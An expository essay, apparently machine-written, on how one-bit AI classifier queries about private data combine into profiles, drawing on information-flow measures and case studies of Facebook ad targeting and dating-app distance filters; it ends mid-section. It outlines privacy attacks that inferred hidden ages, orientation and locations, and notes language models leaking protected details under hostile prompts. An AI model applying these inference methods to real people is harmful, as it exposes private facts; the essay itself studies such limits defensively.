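# How many narrow classifier queries combine into a broad profile of a person, and what can limit the total disclosed

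## What a narrow classifier query is and why each one looks harmless

A classifier query runs an AI classifier once over a person's private data, such as messages, photographs or medical notes, and releases only the classifier's output. Often that output is a one-bit answer, meaning one of two values, such as yes or no. The querier, who asks the question and receives the answer, may be a person, an agency, a company or another AI system, and never sees the underlying data. Researchers in computer security and AI governance have proposed such queries as a way to search private data with little intrusion, and many of the queries do intrude very little when taken one at a time. But composition, the combining of several answers about the same person, can produce a profile, which is a set of facts and predictions about someone identifiable, including some that nobody asked about.

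In *Let's talk about AI and end-to-end encryption*, the cryptographer Matthew Green (2025) described how such queries might arise. Technology companies want to put AI agents on phones, and an agent that answers email, orders food and negotiates with lenders needs access to nearly all of its owner's data. A law enforcement agency could then ask the agent whether the user has any potential child sexual abuse material, whether they have written anything in their private notes that could be hate speech, or "do you think maybe they're cheating on their taxes?" The agency would get the answers without seeing any messages. Green warned that people might talk themselves into calling this "privacy preserving", since no officer searches through anyone's papers and the agency learns something only when the person has probably broken the law. He thought the technical design would matter less than the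 political question of who may talk to the agent.

His examples were close to real proposals. According to Green, the European Union's plan was to scan private messages for child sexual abuse material and, in some versions, for conversations that looked like grooming. The British plan also covered hate speech, terrorism and fraud, and one proposed amendment covered images of migrants crossing the Channel in small boats. Each item on such a list is another yes/no question that somebody can defend on its own.

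In end-to-end encryption, only the sender and the intended recipient can read a message. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues, 2024) explains that an outsider must learn nothing about the content, not even what letter the message begins with or whether it contains a given word. Green's three questions fail this cryptographic standard because even the first answer is a breach. Anyone who defends classifier queries has to accept a looser standard that allows a system to disclose the agreed answer and nothing else.

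### From a score to one bit

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes. Many classifiers first compute a score, then compare it with a threshold to choose a label. For example, a fraud classifier might give a person's messages a score of 0.83, on a scale from 0 to 1, for how closely they resemble known cases of fraud. The messages would be flagged if the threshold were 0.8 but not if it were 0.9. A lower threshold catches more fraudsters but also flags more innocent people, so whoever sets the threshold partly decides what the label means. The querier sees only the label.

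Nobody needs to build a classifier specially for each question any more. A language model becomes one as soon as someone gives it a prompt and restricts what it may output. Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, a group at Google and Google DeepMind, propose that mutually distrustful parties agree beforehand on a model, a prompt, limits on the input and limits on the output. In one of their examples a regulator wants to know whether a business stores customer data safely, and the business does not want to show its code. The model inspects the code and the database, and the only outputs it may give are YES and NO. In another, a landlord worries about damage to a commercial property. The model goes through the day's camera recordings each evening, and landlord and tenant get a notice only if the output is YES. (Silence is an answer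 too. A landlord who hears nothing has learned that the model found no serious damage.)

A neural network or a prompted language model is an opaque classifier: nobody can tell from its parameters or its prompt what function it computes. The landlord's prompt is meant to check whether the space is "severely damaged", but what counts as severe depends on the model. Shumailov and colleagues concede that their guarantees are heuristic because requests in human language are often too imprecise for anyone to express as a mathematical function and prove things about.

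### Letting the answer out and nothing else

The simplest way to keep the data private is to run the classifier on the person's own device and send out only the label. But phones have limited computing power. When Knodel and colleagues looked at Apple's AI features in late 2024, the main on-device model had about three billion parameters, and harder requests went to a larger model on Apple's servers.

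Apple uses trusted hardware for those requests. Knodel and colleagues compare a trusted execution environment, the type of trusted hardware that suits AI, to a lockbox. Someone loads a program into it, the program takes in encrypted data and returns a result, and even the machine's owner cannot watch the computation. The hardware can also produce signed evidence of which program is running, which is called remote attestation. Apple's version keeps no long-term data and sends each request to a different random server. Green considers this much better than ordinary cloud processing but a vastly weaker guarantee than encryption, because it depends on a company getting a lot of complicated hardware and software right. Attackers have repeatedly broken earlier trusted hardware, for example by watching how programs share a processor's memory caches.

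Secure computation relies on mathematics instead of trusted hardware. In secure multi-party computation, several parties jointly compute a result from inputs that none of them can read. In homomorphic encryption, one party computes directly on encrypted data. Both can in principle run any classifier, but they are slow. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, collect figures of five to eight minutes per token (a word or piece of a word) for a seven-billion-parameter language model under such protocols, while trusted hardware slows a model by less than 7 percent. A yes/no answer needs only one token, so five minutes might be bearable for a single question about a short text, but not for the messages of a whole country.

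Duddu and He also built a working system, in which models of seven to nine billion parameters answer free-text questions about a private document inside trusted hardware. An answer takes two or three seconds, plus about nine more for a second model to check it for leaks. The hardware alone did not prevent leaks. Under hostile prompts, two of the three unprotected models disclosed protected details in every answer, and the third did so in 57 percent of answers. Extra training and the checking model reduced this to about 1 percent. Restricting the output to yes or no would prevent most of these leaks, because a single bit cannot hold a name. But the tests measure the share of individual outputs that disclose something protected, so an answer that discloses nothing by itself passes, regardless of what it reveals when combined with earlier answers.

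### The case for asking this way

The best-known argument for narrow queries uses the example of a bomb-sniffing dog. In a 2018 talk, Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, described a police officer facing a bag that may contain a bomb. Without a dog, the officer must either open the bag and see everything in it, some of it perhaps embarrassing, or leave it shut and learn nothing. A dog lets the officer search the bag only if the dog barks. If the dog is perfectly accurate, the officer learns the one fact that matters for security, which is whether the bag contains a bomb. The search is also accountable, because the bag's owner can see that the police used a dog and hear whether it barked.

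Garfinkel thought software could do the dog's job on a large scale, as a screen between the data and the people who would otherwise look at them. He pointed out that auditors can inspect source code and logs more easily than an officer's judgement, and can measure a program's error rate. Software is also less prone to some human abuses, such as US National Security Agency staff looking up partners and former partners, which happened often enough that they had a slang word for it.

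*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2020) turns this intuition into a framework. The goal of structured transparency is to allow approved uses of information while preventing other uses. One obstacle is what the paper calls the bundling problem, which is that it is often hard to share one bit of information without sharing others. A driver's licence proves that its holder is old enough to enter a bar, but it also shows the doorman everything else printed on the card. Surveillance video may settle whether a suspect was in a certain place, but it also shows much more. A classifier query provides that one fact without showing the footage. The framework has five components, which the table applies to Green's agency.

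| Component | What it requires | In Green's scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | The data stay hidden from those who compute on them | The company that runs the servers cannot read the messages |
| Output privacy | The recipient of an answer cannot infer more about the data than the parties intended | The agency cannot work back from its answers to anything else in the messages |
| Input verification | The recipient can check where the data came from | The agency knows that the messages really belong to this person |
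| Output verification | The recipient can check how the computation ran | An auditor can confirm that the approved classifier ran with the approved prompt |
| Flow governance | Everyone with a legitimate stake has a guarantee that the intended use will hold | The agency cannot add a fourth question by itself |

Eric Drexler, who suggested the name "structured transparency", later sketched a security system along these lines in *Security without Dystopia* (2025). In this system, AI systems inside a secure boundary can access rich sources of data and follow any clue, but they can report only specific identifiers of threats. Human investigators may ask only permitted questions tied to a case, and a limited "query budget" is meant to keep them from mass surveillance. Strong evidence of a serious threat can unlock wider access, much as a subpoena does.

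This argument works well for a single question. If the realistic alternative is an officer reading ten years of messages, one yes or no is a large gain in privacy, and refusing it on principle may just mean that the officer reads the messages. But the analogy with a bomb-sniffing dog is weaker than it looks, because much of what makes the dog safe is that it can answer only one question. A handler who wants to ask about something else has to train for it, whereas a language model takes any prompt and, on Duddu and He's figures, gives the next answer in a few seconds. The owner of the bag also sees the dog at work, while the owner of the phone may never find out that anyone asked. Trask and colleagues also warn that a malevolent actor could use all these tools correctly and still use the results to manipulate people.

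### Where the guarantee stops

Input privacy keeps each party's data hidden during a computation, but it doesn't limit what the recipient can infer from the exact result. For example, two colleagues can use a flawless cryptographic protocol to compute their average salary, and each can then work out the other's salary by doubling the average and subtracting their own.

The same thing happens across several queries. Duddu and He open with a doctor's note about a 54-year-old smoker who has chest pain on exertion and a slightly raised level of troponin, a protein that indicates heart damage. An outsider asks only whether the symptoms fit stable angina, which seems harmless. Suppose the outsider then asks whether the patient smokes, whether the patient is over fifty and whether the troponin level is above normal. No single answer contains the note, but after a handful of answers the outsider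 could write out most of it. Perfect input privacy in every run does not prevent this.

Shumailov and colleagues require the model to be stateless, meaning that it retains nothing from one run to the next, so that it cannot leak private data later. This safeguard is sensible for one query, but it complicates capping the total disclosed over many. Enforcing a cap requires a record of what the querier has already been told. Somebody has to keep that record outside the model, and it will itself be sensitive.

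The missing piece is what the framework calls output privacy. To provide it, Trask and colleagues mainly recommend differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can affect the output. They consider it particularly valuable for statistics about many people. A classifier query, however, usually concerns one person, and its answer is meant to depend on that person's data.

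Answers can accumulate in three ways, and a limit that works against one may do little against another. Green's agency runs many queries on one person's data, and the profile grows with each answer.

A querier can also ask one question about everyone. Garfinkel described a search for a bank robber in which the police want the phone numbers that appeared near all three robbed banks. Traditionally, police would collect tens of thousands of people's records and comb through them. A 2014 protocol outputs only the numbers common to all three sets of records, perhaps one or two. Almost everyone contributes a "no" and keeps their privacy, but the search singles somebody out, meaning it finds a description that fits exactly one person in the population. That is the purpose here, but the same search would work just as well for finding who attended three meetings of a political group.

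A querier can also repeat the same question over time, as the landlord's system does every evening. A year of daily answers about damage would reveal little about the tenant, but a year of hourly answers to "is anyone there?" would reveal their working hours, holidays and late nights. Trask and colleagues mention a real example, smart electricity meters, which repeatedly take the same narrow measurement. Detailed usage data can show when people are at home and what they are doing, even which television channel they are watching.

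Real systems are likely to mix all of this, running a growing list of questions on everyone's data every day. Each question could go through its own approval, and each approval could be reasonable. Can anyone cap the total that the answers disclose about a person while keeping each answer useful?

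## How one-bit answers about a person add up

Capping the total disclosed requires a way to measure it, and the obvious measure is the number of answers. Suppose a classifier gives exact yes/no answers about people. One question divides the population into at most two groups, a second can split each of those to make four, and k questions make at most 2^k groups, one for each possible sequence of answers. People with the same sequence look identical to the querier. Ten answers make at most 1,024 groups, and twenty make at most about a million. Giving each of the world's 8.2 billion people a separate group would take at least 33 answers, which allow about 8.6 billion groups, while 32 allow only about 4.3 billion.

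Thirty-three well-chosen yes-or-no answers can single out anyone alive. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan named his blog "33 Bits of Entropy" after this figure, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Those Prying Eyes*. Fewer answers are often enough in practice, because a querier rarely starts from the whole world. Ten can single out one of a company's 1,000 employees, and fifteen can single out someone in a town of 30,000.

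Exactly 33 questions can single out everyone only if each question splits every remaining group almost in half. If the questions are only balanced (half the population gets a yes to each) and independent (no answer helps to predict another), people fall into the groups at random. A person then shares all 33 answers with about one other person on average, and only about 38 percent of people have a group to themselves. Seven more questions raise that share to over 99 percent.

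### Entropy and correlated answers

In information theory, an answer that a fraction p of the population would get conveys log₂(1/p) bits of information, called its surprisal. An answer that half of all people share conveys 1 bit, and one that a quarter share conveys 2. Each bit halves the number of people who could be the person in question. A question's entropy is the average surprisal of its possible answers, weighted by how likely each is. For a yes/no question, it is p·log₂(1/p) + (1−p)·log₂(1/(1−p)), which reaches its maximum of 1 bit when p is one half.

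A primer by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, gives the number of bits that some everyday facts convey about a person's identity. A star sign conveys 3.58 bits and a birthday (without the year) 8.51. Living in ZIP code 40203 in Louisville, Kentucky, which had only 452 residents, conveys 23.81. When facts are independent, their bits add up. Birthday, ZIP code and gender total 33.32 bits, slightly more than the 32.6 needed to single out one person in the world population of 2007, so EFF concludes that these facts probably identify the person exactly.

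The blog post *Privacy and entropy (needs improvement)* (2011) calls calculations of this type somewhat misleading. They do leave out variation, because adding surprisals gives only the average number of people who fit a description. Among 452 residents, each birthday belongs to about 1.2 people on average, but some will belong to three and others to nobody. EFF concedes roughly this in a footnote and recommends using the real distribution of birthdays in the ZIP code.

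Correlated answers yield less information than the same number of independent ones. Someone who already knows that a person was born on 2 January gains nothing from hearing that the person is a Capricorn. Someone who knows only that the birthday is in December gains 1.63 bits from hearing this, compared with 3.58 bits for someone who knows nothing about the birthday. In general, the entropy of two answers together equals the entropy of the first plus the uncertainty that remains about the second once the first is known. If a querier asks ten balanced questions and each answer matches the one before it for 90 percent of people, the first answer yields 1 bit and each later one at most 0.47, so all ten yield at most about 5.2 bits.

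The later answers add little only because the querier could already predict them. After one question, the querier can guess the next answer with 90 percent accuracy without asking, and that guess belongs in the profile too. A system that counted only new bits against a querier's limit would get the total right but miss that one approved question had also partly answered another.

### Rare answers

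Classifiers that look for wrongdoing or illness usually flag few people, so a positive answer gives much more information than a negative one, and the gap widens quickly as positives become rarer. Cook (2017), in *Quantifying the information content of personal data*, uses tongue rolling as an example. If three quarters of people can do it, learning that someone can roll their tongue gives 0.415 bits of information, and learning that they can't gives 2. The average is 0.81, but Cook points out that the maximum also matters for identifiability.

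| Share of people flagged | Bits from a "yes" | Bits from a "no" | Average bits | People in the world who fit a "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4.1 billion |
| 10% | 3.3 | 0.15 | 0.47 | 820 million |
| 1% | 6.6 | 0.014 | 0.08 | 82 million |
| 0.1% | 10 | 0.0014 | 0.011 | 8.2 million |

A classifier that flags 1 person in 1,000 releases about 0.011 bits per answer on average. Identifying one person among everyone alive takes about 33 bits. If regulators counted average bits, a querier could ask nearly 2,900 such questions before reaching that total. Most people would disclose very little under that rule, but the classifier releases about 10 bits about anyone it flags, almost a third of what it takes to identify them.

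A few rare positives can therefore be enough to identify someone. Suppose four independent classifiers each flag 1 percent of people, and all four flag the same person. Only one person in 100 million has that combination, or about 80 people in the world. With a fifth such positive, the expected number drops below one. In the extreme case, a single yes to "Is this person the Secretary-General of the United Nations?" identifies someone, while a no reveals almost nothing. Telling everyone in the world apart takes 33 answers, but a particular person may be identifiable from far fewer, so 33 is not a safe limit on the answers disclosed about one person.

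Here too, positive answers narrow the pool less when the classifiers tend to flag the same people. If each classifier flags half of the people the previous one flagged, four positives leave about 10 million people instead of 80 people. The flags in Matthew Green's scenario would probably overlap this way, since someone who cheats on their taxes is presumably more likely than average to commit other types of fraud. Without data on the overlap, nobody can say whether four flags leave millions of people or only dozens.

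### Choosing the next question

A querier who can see each answer before choosing the next question may need far fewer questions than one who must choose them all in advance. Suppose the querier knows that a person was born within a certain 100-year period (36,525 days), wants the exact date, and may ask only "was this person born before this date?" for dates of their choice. An adaptive querier asks about the middle date, which rules out about half of the days, and then repeats this with the days that remain. Sixteen questions are always enough, because their answers can distinguish 2^16 (65,536) dates, while fifteen can distinguish only 2^15 (32,768).

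A querier who must submit every question in advance needs 36,524 questions, one for each boundary between neighbouring days. If the list left out the boundary between 3 May and 4 May 1980, people born on those two days would get identical answers to every question.

But the fixed list is this long only because the querier has to use thresholds. Without that restriction, the querier can number the days from 0 to 36,524 in binary, which takes 16 digits, and submit 16 questions in advance, one for each digit. The answers together give the date. The question for the last digit is whether the person was born on an odd-numbered day of the period, and the others sort the days into alternating blocks of various lengths. A human reviewer would see no point in such questions, but each is a valid function with a one-bit output, and software can compute it as easily as a threshold.

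Boreale and Pampaloni prove in *Quantitative Information Flow under Generic Leakage Functions and Adaptive Adversaries* that, if every question has a definite answer, a fixed list of questions reveals at least as much as an adaptive strategy, provided that the list contains every question the adaptive querier could ask. The halving strategy asks at most 16 questions per run, but it draws on 36,524 different ones, exactly as many as the fixed list contains. In their most extreme example, one of N envelopes contains a secret, and each of the others contains a note with the number of the envelope that holds it. An adaptive querier opens at most two envelopes, while a querier who ignores the notes may have to open N − 1.

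With unlimited questions, adaptive and fixed querying can reveal the same maximum amount about a person, so adaptivity only affects how fast the querier reaches it. Forbidding adaptivity would slow down a querier limited to a narrow type of question, but it would do much less against one who can submit any classifier.

Boreale and Pampaloni also test a limit of two questions per person. An attacker has a hospital table that lists ten patients' diseases but not their names, and knows that John Doe is one of them. The attacker may ask the hospital for any two of John Doe's ZIP code, age and discharge date. These answers have more than two possible values, but the logic is the same. One adaptive strategy, which they say is not optimal, raises the attacker's chance of picking the right row from 10 to 60 percent, and all three answers would raise it to 80 percent. The right row shows John Doe's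 disease, even though the attacker never asked the hospital about it. When the hospital adds a random error of up to one year to his age, the 60 percent chance falls only to 53 percent.

### Wrong answers

Classifier errors reduce how much each answer reveals about the truth. If a classifier errs at random in 10 percent of cases, an answer to a balanced question conveys at most 0.53 bits about the true fact, because 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain about whether the answer is right. A querier then needs at least 60 or so answers, instead of 33, to single out one person in the world.

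Boreale and Pampaloni prove that asking a deterministic classifier the same question about the same data again adds nothing, because the answer is always the same. Asking five different classifiers can help if their errors are independent. If each is wrong 10 percent of the time, a majority vote is wrong in only about 0.9 percent of cases, because at least three must err at once. But independence is a strong assumption. Classifiers trained on similar data will probably misread the same sarcastic message, and five rewordings of one prompt to the same language model are likely to share even more of their errors.

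The figure of 0.53 bits measures only what the querier learns about the true fact, such as whether somebody smokes, so it understates how much a wrong answer can help identify a person. If a deterministic classifier wrongly labels a man a smoker, it will repeat the error every time it runs on the same messages, and the label will separate him from everyone labeled a non-smoker. Suppose the querier also has a leaked set of messages under a pseudonym and runs the same classifiers on those. If the messages are the same, the labels will match, whether true or false, and each balanced answer provides a full bit of information about whose messages they are.

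Small errors also do little to protect the people counted in published totals. A system might run a classifier over everyone and publish only how many people it flagged in various groups. In *Exposed! A Survey of Attacks on Private Data*, Dwork, Smith and colleagues describe an attack by Dinur and Nissim on such releases. Suppose 1,000 people each have a secret bit, such as whether they carry a gene for Alzheimer's disease, and the system publishes the number of carriers in every possible subset, accurate to within 10 people. The attacker goes through every possible assignment of bits to people and picks one that fits all the published numbers to within 10.

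One of the published subsets consists of exactly the true carriers, although the attacker does not know which. For that subset, the true count and the attacker's count are both within 10 of the published count, so the attacker has misclassified at most 20 carriers. The same reasoning applies to the non-carriers, so the attacker is right about at least 960 of the 1,000 people. No one could publish or search through 2^1000 counts, but later attacks need only about as many questions as there are people, as long as the error in each count is much smaller than the square root of the population.

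### What a count of bits leaves out

It takes one bit to record whether a person has HIV, and also one bit to record whether they were born on an odd-numbered day. The HIV answer may be the most sensitive fact in the record, but the number of people who share an answer doesn't measure how sensitive it is.

Entropy can be a poor measure of how hard a secret is to guess. Suppose a person's password is 123456 with probability one half and otherwise a random choice among 2^64 strings. Its entropy is 33 bits, about as many as it takes to identify one person among everyone alive, yet a thief who tries 123456 has a 50% chance of getting in.

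For this reason, researchers in quantitative information flow, the branch of computer security that measures how much systems leak, developed measures based on an adversary's chance of success. The computer scientist Geoffrey Smith proposed one of these, min-entropy leakage, for an adversary who gets one guess at the secret. Seeing the answers can raise the probability that the adversary's best guess is right. The leakage is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the average probability afterwards to the probability before. If the answers raise the chance from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 125, the ratio is 8 and the leakage is 3 bits.

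On this measure too, k one-bit answers leak at most k bits. The adversary can prepare one guess for each of the 2^k possible sequences of answers. This is no better than having 2^k guesses instead of one, so the chance of success grows by a factor of at most 2^k. The limit holds even if the answers are wrong or correlated, or if the adversary chooses each question based on earlier answers.

Many adversaries need only part of a secret or an approximation of it. A blackmailer may need only one embarrassing fact, whichever it is, and an insurer only a rough idea of someone's health. *Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2012) introduced g-leakage to cover such cases. A gain function g assigns a value to each pair of a guess and a true secret, usually from 0 for a useless guess to 1 for a perfect one. The adversary picks the guess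 with the highest expected gain, and g-leakage is the logarithm of the factor by which the answers increase that expected gain. If only an exact guess counts, g-leakage equals min-entropy leakage.

Two years later, Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues showed in *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities* that even this measure can give very different leaks the same value. Imagine 1,000 users with random 10-bit passwords and a program that reveals the password of one random user. For an adversary who needs the entire list, the chance of success rises from 2^−10000 to 2^−9990, which is still practically zero. For an adversary who needs only one password, no matter whose, it rises from 1 in 1,024 to certainty. The leakage is 10 bits in both cases. Alvim and colleagues therefore also subtract the chance of success before the leak from the chance after it, which gives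 a negligible number for the entire list and 0.999 for any one password. Subtraction can also hide important differences. A rise from 0.000001 to 0.300001 seems far more serious than a rise from 0.4 to 0.7, but the difference is 0.3 both times.

The Miracle Theorem is more useful for setting limits. It states that a system's maximum min-entropy leakage, taken over everything an adversary might believe beforehand, is also an upper limit on its g-leakage for every gain function. Alvim and colleagues prove a similar limit for secrets that the system doesn't process but that are correlated with ones it does. For example, learning whether somebody smokes can at most double a querier's chance of correctly guessing whether they drink, however closely smoking and drinking are correlated.

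The guarantee covers even traits nobody asked about, but it is weak. Ten one-bit answers can multiply an adversary's chance of guessing a secret by up to 1,024, so the guarantee protects only secrets the adversary had almost no chance of guessing beforehand.

All these averages also understate how much a rare positive answer reveals. Before a query about a condition that affects 1 person in 1,000, the best guess is "no", which is right 99.9 percent of the time. An exact answer raises this to 100 percent, so the min-entropy leakage is only 0.0014 bits. *Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (2022) instead measures leakage separately for each answer an adversary might see. For a person with the condition, a "yes" can make a correct guess up to 1,000 times as likely, which is again a leakage of about 10 bits.

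### When harmless answers are combined

Kawamoto, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi (2016), in *On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow*, worked out how these leakages combine when several systems process the same secret. If the systems' errors are independent, their combined worst-case min-entropy leakage is never more than the sum of their separate worst cases, and it can be much less. For example, if a classifier is wrong 10 percent of the time and half of all people have the trait, one answer raises the chance of a correct guess from 50 to 90 percent, a leakage of 0.85 bits. A second classifier with the same error rate leaves the chance at 90 percent, because the adversary has to guess at random whenever the two disagree. A third breaks the ties and raises the chance to about 97 percent.

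The sum of the separate leakages no longer limits the total once we fix what the adversary believes beforehand. Suppose only 10 percent of people have the trait. The best guess is then "no", which is right 90 percent of the time. After a yes from one classifier, the odds are even, so the adversary still can't do better than "no" and the leakage is zero. After a yes from two independent classifiers, the probability of the trait is 90 percent, and the adversary should switch to "yes". Averaged over all possible answers, the chance of guessing right is now 97.2 percent. The two queries together leak 0.11 bits, even though a reviewer who checked each one separately would correctly find that it leaks nothing.

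Kawamoto and colleagues give a corrected limit that holds for any prior beliefs, but in this example the limit is 3.17 bits, nearly thirty times the true value. The correction grows with each query and disappears only if all values of the secret are equally likely beforehand, which is rarely true of the traits people most want to hide.

Dependence between the answers makes the problem worse. In another of their examples, a system first releases the result of a coin toss, then releases whether the coin matches a secret bit. Each output alone reveals nothing about the secret, but together they reveal all of it. The same can happen with classifiers. Suppose one reports whether somebody was born on an odd-numbered day, and another reports whether exactly one of two things is true: that the person was born on an odd-numbered day, or that the person has HIV. About half the population gets a yes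 to each question regardless of HIV status, but anybody who sees both answers can work out who is infected. The total disclosed is still only two bits, but adding up what each answer reveals about HIV on its own gives a figure close to zero, which misses what the two reveal together.

In principle, an analyst could avoid such surprises by calculating the combined leakage directly. That requires a table with the probability of every sequence of answers for every possible secret, and the table grows exponentially with the number of queries. Kawamoto and colleagues consider the calculation infeasible for large systems. If the system is a black box, the analyst has to use statistics to estimate even the leakage of its components. Boreale and Pampaloni show that even one query can be hard to analyze. For a system described by a logical formula, deciding whether any single query would leak anything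 is NP-hard, which means nobody knows an efficient method that works for all such formulas.

### Singling out as a test

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation mentions singling out as one way of identifying a person but doesn't define the term. *Towards Formalizing the GDPR's Notion of Singling Out* (Cohen and Nissim, 2019) turns it into a mathematical test for data releases. An attacker sees the release and must name a predicate, a yes/no function of a person's record, that is true of exactly one person in the data. Any one-bit classifier applied to a person's record is a predicate, and so is any yes/no combination of classifiers.

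An attacker can find a predicate that fits exactly one person by luck, even if the release leaked nothing. Given 365 random Americans, an attacker who has seen no data can guess "born on March 15th" and have a 37 percent chance of matching exactly one of them. The test therefore compares the attacker's success rate with a baseline, which is the rate that luck would achieve with an equally specific description. If the attacker names a vegan concert pianist who speaks Dutch and was born on March 15th, even a 10 percent success rate would be strong evidence of a leak, because almost no random group of 365 contains such a person. Cohen and Nissim use the term "predicate singling out" for success well above the baseline.

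Several releases can each pass this test but fail it when combined. An exact count, such as the number of people in a database whom a classifier flags, passes on its own. But some collections of counts let an attacker single someone out almost every time, using a description so specific that it would almost never match anyone by chance. For this attack to work, the number of counts only has to grow slightly faster than the logarithm of the number of people in the database.

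Cohen and Nissim prove that k-anonymity, which requires every description in a release to fit at least k people, does not remove the risk of singling out, contrary to what EU data protection advisers had concluded. Typical k-anonymity software produces descriptions so detailed that an attacker can pick one person out of the group of k by adding one more condition, which works about 37 percent of the time. Differential privacy does prevent predicate singling out.

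The test is lenient because it assumes that the records are a random sample and that the attacker knows nothing beyond the release. An attacker with outside knowledge could do better. Even so, two releases that each pass the test can fail it when combined. In one construction, the first release is a secret key computed from part of the data, and the second is one person's record encrypted with that key. Either release is useless alone, but anyone who has both can decrypt the whole record.

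## What has been learned about people from yes/no answers

Companies were answering narrow questions about private data long before anyone proposed using AI classifiers for this. Facebook advertisers could choose what kind of person would see an ad and then learn whether anyone had seen it, even though they could not read people's profiles. Some dating apps hid how far away a user was but let others filter for people within a chosen distance. Several research groups have tested how much hidden information they could recover from such answers.

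### Questions in the form of advertisements

Korolova (2011), in *Privacy Violations Using Microtargeted Ads*, tested Facebook's advertising system in the spring and summer of 2010. Advertisers could target people by any combination of sex, age, location, college, workplace, relationship status and interests. Facebook showed each ad only to users who matched, and reported almost immediately how many people had seen it. Its executives had promised that advertisers would not get anyone's personal information, but the system also used details that users had hidden from public view to decide who matched. If a description fits only one person, the reported count can only be one or zero, which gives the advertiser a one-bit answer about that person.

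Korolova used targeted ads to infer the age of a friend who had made her date of birth visible only to herself. Korolova knew her friend's employer and college, and nobody else at that small workplace had attended the same college. She ran the same ad in five campaigns, each aimed at women with that employer and college but at a different age from 33 to 37. Only the ad for 35-year-olds appeared to anyone, and the friend was 35. The test cost a few cents. Korolova had chosen the age range from what she already knew about her friend, but she points out that she could have started with ads for people under 30 and over 30 and narrowed the range from there.

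The four ads that nobody saw would have proved little by themselves. An ad may go unseen because the person doesn't match its targeting, because she didn't log in that week, or because other advertisers bid more for the space. The ad she did see removed most of this doubt, since it showed that she was online and that the bid was high enough.

Korolova also inferred the sexual orientation of a woman who was not her Facebook friend and who showed this information only to friends. This time the description consisted of the woman's gender, age, location and one obscure interest listed publicly on her profile. According to Korolova, the same method would work for relationship status, political and religious affiliation, and exact birthday.

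Korolova had another method for learning facts that people had never entered on Facebook. If an advertiser shows one person an ad for marriage counselling and that person clicks on it, the advertiser has some reason to think the marriage is in trouble. For ethical reasons, she tested this only with harmless subjects, such as whether somebody was hiring for his team. An advertiser could also learn what times of day a person used Facebook. To show why this matters, she mentions a custody case in which a father relied on evidence that the mother had been on Facebook when she was supposed to be at events with her children.

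Facebook reviewed each campaign before it ran. As far as Korolova could tell, the review covered the ad's text and picture, and hers were innocuous. Even a reviewer who looked at the targeting might have found nothing wrong with any one of the five campaigns, because many advertisers want to reach 35-year-old graduates and the friend's age could be learned only by comparing the campaigns.

Korolova's case study had no systematic sample. She ran more than 30 campaigns for less than $10 in total, some only to learn how the system behaved, and reported successes with a few people, so her results don't give a success rate. She conjectured that an advertiser could probably collect enough background knowledge to single out anyone, but did not test this rigorously.

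Within a week of hearing from Korolova, Facebook began suggesting a broader audience to advertisers whose ads would reach fewer than about 20 people. Korolova thought this made the attack harder but not impossible, because an attacker could fill the audience with fake accounts. She preferred a system that would match ads only against information that users had made public. An advertiser could then run any number of campaigns of the first type without learning more than the person's public page already showed. But ads would become less precise, which would give Facebook a reason to press its users to publish more. In 2018, Faizullabhoy and Korolova showed that privacy violations and ads aimed at a single person were still feasible on Facebook, which had since added more powerful targeting tools.

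### Distance filters in dating apps

Dhondt, Le Pochat and colleagues (2024), in *Swipe Left for Identity Theft*, examined 15 dating apps with at least 10 million downloads each, using the versions current in January 2023. They tried to locate only profiles they had created themselves. Six of the apps revealed a user's exact or nearly exact position.

Four of the six, Badoo, Bumble, Hinge and Hily, did so through a distance filter, which shows someone only people within, say, ten kilometres. Whether a particular person appears in the results is a yes/no answer about whether they are that close. Most such answers reveal little, but if the person disappears from the results when the querier moves slightly further away, the distance must be almost exactly ten kilometres. Each distance measured this way places the person on a circle around the querier's position, and three circles centred on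 different spots are generally enough to locate the person, because they meet at only one point. The querier doesn't need to travel, since phones can report false positions to the apps.

In principle, finding a location takes very few answers. A city that measures 20 by 20 kilometres contains 40,000 squares with sides of 100 metres, and sixteen yes/no answers are enough to single out one of them. Dhondt and colleagues' method needs more because it moves in small steps, but the filter gives a new answer every time somebody uses it.

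Hinge and Hily did not display distances, but their filters used exact ones, so hiding the number did little good while people could still use the filters to test it. The other two apps, Grindr and happn, leaked numerical distances. Grindr, whose users are mainly gay and bisexual men, let people hide their distance, and always hid it in countries such as Egypt where it considered users to be at high risk. Dhondt and colleagues found that they could still infer the distance from how the app selected nearby profiles.

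Dhondt and colleagues note that locating a person repeatedly can reveal where they live and work, and that disclosing even a single visit to a clinic may embarrass them. To learn all this, the querier would need to ask only how near the person is.

Seven apps resisted the attack. Tinder and LOVOO divide the map into squares about a mile or a kilometre wide and treat everyone in a square as if they were at the same point. Five others use only the user's town. (The researchers could not test the remaining two, Tantan and Jaumo.) A querier can ask these seven apps any number of questions and still learn only the square or the town. This works because the apps discard the exact location before computing any answer, so nobody has to count questions or recognise suspicious ones. Users lose little, since hardly anyone looking for a date needs to know a stranger's location to within a few metres.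 It is much harder to say which details a classifier that searches messages for signs of fraud could discard without making its answers useless.

Dhondt and colleagues reported their findings to all 15 companies. Nine said they had fixed leaks, so some of these apps probably no longer behave as they did in 2023.

### How many interests make someone unique

To ask about one person, Korolova needed a description that fitted nobody else. *Unique on Facebook* (González-Cabañas, Cuevas and colleagues, 2021) measured how detailed such a description has to be.

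Facebook assigns its users interests, such as "Italian food", based on what they do on Facebook and other websites. Each assignment is in effect a one-bit output, since a person either has the interest or doesn't. Researchers collected the interests of 2,390 people who had installed a browser extension. The median person had 426. For each person, they chose up to 25 interests and asked Facebook's advertising tool how many of 1.5 billion users in 50 countries had all of them. They did this once with the person's rarest interests and once with a random selection.

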